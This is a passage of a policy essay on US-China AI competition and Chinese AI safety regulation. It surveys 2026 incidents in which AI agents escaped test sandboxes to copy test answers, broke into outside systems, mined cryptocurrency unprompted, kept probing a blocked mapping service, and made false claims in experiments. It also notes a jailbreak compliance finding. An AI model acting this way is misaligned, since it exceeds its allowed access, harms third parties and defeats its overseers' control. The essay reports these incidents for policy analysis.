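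The report's seven main recommendations begin with widening the American lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions. They don't include monitoring Chinese laboratories, which Drexel and Kelley had proposed, or preparing for catastrophes abroad, which Drexel and Withers had proposed.

In *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week the report was published, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called the report groundbreaking. He agreed that the United States needed a clear lead and that cooperation with China on catastrophic risk had been an illusion, though he would remain open to such cooperation. He was less enthusiastic about Drexel's proposals for new ethics bodies.

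In the same month, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticized the *Foreign Affairs* essay as an example of people using a supposed arms race with China to justify dropping established limits on risk. The charge is unfair to that essay, in which Drexel and Kelley urged American companies and the government to do more about safety. It fits Drexel's 2025 advice somewhat better, although that advice concerned how America presents AI to other countries, not loosening rules at home.

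Others who wanted America to stay ahead, including Drexel's former co-author Withers, gave risk more prominence. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) treat managing AI's risks as a way to drive American leadership. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive strategy.

### Doubts about lasting dominance

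On June 30, 2026, Drexel published *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The essay compares three answers to the question of how American values might prevail in AI.

Drexel now thinks it unlikely that whoever wins the technical race will gain so much power that its values spread by themselves. This idea, breakaway dominance, is the view he finds most common in Washington. Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones and spend a fraction as much, and he doubts that either country could hold a decisive lead for long. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years.

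Another answer is that countries export their values along with their AI products. Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values", and a foreign government that buys a Chinese "smart city" gets its surveillance cameras too. Drexel complains that the United States has no comparable idea of what democratic AI should do. He writes that American companies give ethics and safety much more attention than Chinese ones do, but that their efforts are often "window dressing". He wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to work out a vision of democratic AI.

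He calls the remaining possibility "emergent control regimes", meaning rules and institutions that rivals build over time because each gains from them. Nuclear arms control is his model. An agreement between Washington and Moscow seemed fanciful early in the Cold War, but treaties, inspections and test bans followed. He sees openings for such regimes to cover AI in autonomous weapons, gene editing and high-risk industries.

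Drexel values such controls partly as a way to compete. He praises President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech because it made America look responsible and forced the Soviet Union into costly reactor projects abroad. He does not mention that the program also helped nuclear weapons spread. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States.

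Drexel dismisses as idealistic both meetings between scientists and "red-teaming exchanges", in which each side would help look for weaknesses in AI models. They may be idealistic, but they are also among the few forms of cooperation that could catch a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone.

The essay does not mention AI accidents. In 2023 Drexel feared that Chinese AI systems would fail, whereas in 2026 he mostly fears that they will work as Beijing intends. A reader can share both fears, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a surveillance system can be both oppressive and reliable.

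Drexel's view of American superiority changed less than it appears. He had already written in 2025 that the nuclear advantage was short-lived and that a narrow focus on technical superiority wasted diplomatic opportunities. And a lead can be worth having even if it doesn't last. But in 2025 he also warned that near-equal capabilities would be hazardous, and a gap of a few months is close to equal. If he was right, that hazard already exists, and he says little in the 2026 essay about how to live with it.

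### Does a wider lead make anyone safer?

If countries that are slightly behind take the greatest risks, then keeping China slightly behind is dangerous. Drexel and Withers came close to saying this in 2024, when they wrote that America's lead might be a strategic advantage but that Beijing's sense of being behind could still make an AI catastrophe more likely. A year later, Drexel recommended extending that lead as far as possible.

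Drexel replies that near-equal capabilities would be worse. When the 2025 report came out, he said, "Even near-equal AI capabilities between the superpowers become hazardous," because China will not cooperate and the two countries would probably end up in a race to the bottom. He added in the report that the race was already under way and that nobody had a better feasible alternative.

A mathematical model of such races gives each side some support. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will use a new technology before learning to make it safe, if an accident would also harm its rival. When the country behind is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up, presumably because a gamble is unlikely to succeed. When it is closer to the leader and the two are highly hostile, it cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and the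 shared risk falls if it catches up.

So being three months behind could be more dangerous than being either level or three years behind, though the model does not define the dangerous range in months. Widening the lead would help if it put China well out of reach, but could do harm if it only kept China from drawing level. Drexel describes two very hostile powers that are close together, and under the model it is better in that case to let the laggard catch up. By 2026 he also doubted that America could keep a decisive lead for long, which makes the case for widening it much weaker.

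The size of the gap is uncertain. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, puts it at two to three months. He says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that it was once 12 to 14 months and shrank while Washington tightened its export controls on chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at several months or more and says a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, the controls have slowed China's progress but have only delayed its development of very powerful AI. None of these estimates suggests that China is about to fall far behind.

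Chip controls can also reduce danger by limiting what China can build, a point Joe Webster made in the subtitle of his 2023 interview with Drexel and Kelley. A country cannot have an accident with a system it can neither build nor copy. The effect on capability may outweigh the effect on haste, but nobody has measured either.

Drexel's reply also doesn't explain how a race to the bottom would lead to accidents, since the race he describes is about norms, for instance on autonomous weapons and gene editing. The best way to connect the two is to argue that a comfortable lead would give American laboratories time to test their models properly. This would be a good argument if the laboratories used the time that way, but the 2025 report recommends using the lead to get further ahead.

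Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the spring of 2026, describes how American technology companies have invoked China to win military contracts and fend off regulation. It also disputes that Beijing is racing toward artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at nearly any mental task. China's main AI plan aims to get AI into every industry quickly and does not mention artificial general intelligence. Nor has the government pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build it would require.

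If this is right, it weakens the argument that China's most advanced laboratories will take risks to catch up, but it doesn't make China safe. When Drexel and Withers wrote about integrating AI into complex systems, they had in mind hurrying it into factories, hospitals and power stations. The likely accidents would involve ordinary models in badly prepared workplaces.

Graylin objects to the assumption that China won't cooperate. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both do best by cooperating, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each needs confidence in the other. He therefore wants the two governments to talk about AI safety. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, agrees that neither country can fully deal with AI's risks alone, and GCSP's *The U.S.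 And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes the major powers as starting to agree about the worst of them. Drexel's doubts about verification still apply, because each government would also need to know whether the other was cooperating.

The race may also affect China's safety culture, which Drexel considered the greatest danger. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but if the problem is common, American talk of winning makes Chinese AI more dangerous.

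## Chinese safety policy and AI accidents since the essay

People in China who argue for AI guardrails have had more influence since 2023 than Drexel and Kelley expected, though mostly on voluntary guidance. The worst known incidents with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have come from American companies.

### Is China indifferent to AI risk?

In what they say and publish, China's leaders take the risk seriously. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, as part of a reform plan running to 2029. That September, a framework published under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*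 (2026) traces the idea from that framework to Xi Jinping's statement in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. At the same time, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

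The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's closest counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University, and has mainly represented China abroad. It is not a regulator and cannot require companies to hand over models for testing.

The CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Thorbecke, it warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should watch whether this could exceed human control. Like the two earlier versions, it is guidance. It describes risks and recommends countermeasures but sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

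The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 are more specific. Under them, developers should improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These too are guidelines, and there is little sign of enforcement. Five months later, Tencent had to explain why agents on its cloud had tried to get around a mapping service's defenses, and the main press reports on the case mention no action by the regulator.

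China enforces binding AI rules, but they are mostly about content. Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have generally had to assess its security and register it with the CAC. The testing standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and says a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 products.

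This fits Drexel and Kelley's reply that Chinese AI law exists largely to keep companies obedient. But a government that prizes control also has reason to fear AI it can't control, and it could use the registration system to demand tests for dangerous abilities as well as forbidden opinions. So far, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but don't require them.

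### What Chinese laboratories do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for weaknesses. Some laboratories now also write openly about the risks of agents. In its July 2026 technical report on the Kimi K3 model, the Beijing company Moonshot AI warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may cheat to complete a task. In early experiments, agents repeatedly crashed the systems they ran on, so Moonshot moved them into better isolated ones, according to National Business Daily's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a new unit for model and agent safety in October.

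Outside assessments have been less favorable. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This measures how easily people can misuse a model, not how often it causes accidents, but it suggests that DeepSeek had put less work into safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai safety grades of about D. Meta and xAI received similar grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Within a year, both companies were explaining how their models had broken into other organizations' computers.

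### Incidents in China

Researchers linked to Alibaba described one of the earliest cases in a technical paper. Their agent, ROME, connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being told to do either. Security systems caught and stopped the activity, according to a Reuters investigation recounted in *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (Huang, 2026).

The Kimi K3 case is disputed. On August 7, 2026, the American company Frontier Security said the model had gotten out of a closed test environment and copied the test answers from a public website. In The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the company's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the model lacked guardrails and called it "a very good hacking model". The AI Security Institute, which had built the testing software, called the company's claims inaccurate and irresponsible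 and blamed Frontier Security's test setup. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

Kimi K3 did not break into anyone's system, whoever was at fault. The episode is worrying mainly because Moonshot has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can run a copy, and Moonshot can't withdraw those copies if somebody finds a serious flaw.

Between September 28 and October 8, 2026, a large group of Tencent's AI agents tried to answer everyday questions about places in China, such as which zoo entrance most people navigate to. They searched Amap, a mapping service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, and when Amap blocked them, many kept trying to get around its defenses. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Swarmchasers traced the agents to Tencent's cloud and exchanged messages with a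 few of them.

Swarmchasers counted 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap. Most failed, though some returned data, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had defeated Amap's main protections. On October 16 Tencent confirmed that agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). Tencent said it had been evaluating other developers' models, its own Hunyuan models were not responsible, and it was tightening its controls. If Tencent is right, another developer's model was partly at fault, but Tencent was still responsible for supervising the agents because it was running the evaluation.

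### Incidents in the United States

OpenAI's best-known case came in July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one escaped their isolated test environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to take the answers to the test. Kimi K3 also obtained answers it was not supposed to have, but from a public website.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In a separate case in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

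Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet, and the testers had told them they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless judged their behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

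A Meta model got onto the internet during testing and hacked another company. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during security tests.

None of these incidents, Chinese or American, came close to a catastrophe, and several don't count as accidents in the strict sense because nobody has shown serious harm. The American incidents were clearly worse than the known Chinese ones. American models broke into the systems of companies and a government program, while the Chinese cases resulted in some stolen computing time, a set of copied test answers and a small amount of map data.

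### Who disclosed the incidents, and how fast?

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | By March 2026 | Its developers described it in a research paper. |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 2026 | Nobody told the Australian government until September. |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. |
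| Kimi K3 | By August 2026 | Frontier Security announced it on August 7. Moonshot declined to comment. |
| Tencent and Amap | September 28 to October 8, 2026 | Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on October 4 and a full one on October 14. Tencent confirmed the behavior on October 16. |

Tencent acknowledged the problem 12 days after the preliminary report and two days after the full one. By contrast, the Australian government heard nothing about the Medicare breach for roughly three months. But Tencent was responding to outsiders who had already published the evidence, so its speed is weak evidence of whether it would have disclosed the problem on its own.

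OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. It has published far more about its agents' failures than any Chinese company has, but Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI admitted causing it. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website, an incident the company had not disclosed.

Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Neither rule guarantees that the public will hear promptly. Drexel and Kelley feared that Chinese officials would withhold bad news, as they did with SARS, and requiring companies to report to officials quickly does not prevent that.

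### How Chinese media covered them

If "disaster amnesia" applied to AI, one would expect Chinese media to cover foreign failures and keep quiet about domestic ones. They did cover foreign failures. In 2026, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, the Communist Party newspaper's website, published *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！*, which compared OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to the *Terminator* films. The article emphasized that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model to investigate after American models refused to analyze the attack.

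But Chinese outlets also covered the Tencent case quickly and in detail, in sharp contrast to the silence that Drexel and Kelley described. The day after the full report came out, Yue's *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (2026), in National Business Daily, explained how the researchers had traced the agents to Tencent. It also listed similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the same day, Guancha's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026) noted that Tencent had not formally answered the researchers' questions before they published.

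Some of the coverage was defensive. An unnamed insider told Yue that the agents had done nothing abnormal, which is hard to reconcile with Tencent's own statement a day later. National Business Daily sought comment from Moonshot and reported both sides of the Kimi K3 dispute, but it also claimed in a headline on its website that tests had found Chinese AI far safer than American AI in cybersecurity. The tests had actually found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking.

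Tencent made its admission on X, which the Chinese government blocks. Chinese readers still learned of it from reports such as Wei's *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？* (2026) in the Beijing News.

The Tencent case is an easy test of press freedom because it embarrassed one private company, did little damage to another, and killed no one. An AI failure in a government hospital would be a much better test, because officials would have a reason to hide it.

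### Why are there fewer known incidents in China?

Weaker models probably explain much of the difference. Most of the serious American intrusions happened during cybersecurity tests, and a model that can't break into a company's network won't do so by accident. British and American government testers measured Kimi K3's hacking ability in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

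On the hardest part of that test, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 tasks, while the best American model completed 20 on average. The testers also ran a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network. Kimi K3 completed about 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American model, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

If this explanation is right, the gap in incidents may not last. According to *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation by Baptista and Chen (2026), CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading American rivals. If incidents followed the same lag, China's equivalent of the Hugging Face break-in would come between about October 2026 and January 2027. The Tencent case falls within that period but was much milder. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric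 Xu, also suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encounter such cases.

Chinese models do not seem to behave better than American ones. In one experiment, agents competed for a simulated business contract, and those running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim about their product in 84 to 88 percent of sessions. American models produced similar results. Baptista and Chen examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations of deception and other worrying behavior by agents using Chinese models. They found no evidence that any such agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what the models might do than of how often they cause trouble in ordinary use.

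Low use of AI is also an unlikely explanation for China's short list of incidents. Thorbecke writes that the country has nearly 1,000 large language models, that its industry has invested heavily in agents and that even people without technical training have been eager to try them. Use inside laboratories may matter more, since most of the American intrusions began there. If Chinese companies seldom test whether their models can hack, they will have few accidents during such tests, and the short list could be a sign of too little safety work.

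Underreporting is the explanation closest to Drexel and Kelley's argument, and nobody can rule it out. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Baptista and Chen that nobody knows whether China has had a case like Hugging Face, because companies might not report it publicly. Chinese AI companies face less public scrutiny than American ones, and fewer of their employees have spoken out. Swarmchasers found Tencent's agents because the agents had left traces on a public website. Agents that misbehaved only inside a company's network would have been much harder for outsiders to find.

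The count of known incidents therefore isn't enough to determine which country has more accidents per risky system. But the more serious known incidents in 2026 were in the United States, the opposite of what most readers of the 2023 essay would have expected.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again when Xi visited President Trump in Washington in late September 2026. According to Thorbecke, the summit's safety measures included a new channel for reporting AI-related incidents.

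A channel like this addresses the danger that worried Drexel and Kelley most, an accident that China conceals until it has spread. But it helps only after an accident has happened, and it depends on Beijing's willingness to use it when the news is embarrassing. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call.

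She would rather see companies and researchers in the two countries exchange information directly, before an accident happens. That would also help with a problem on the American side, because governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent breached a government's portal, and that government heard nothing about it for about three months.
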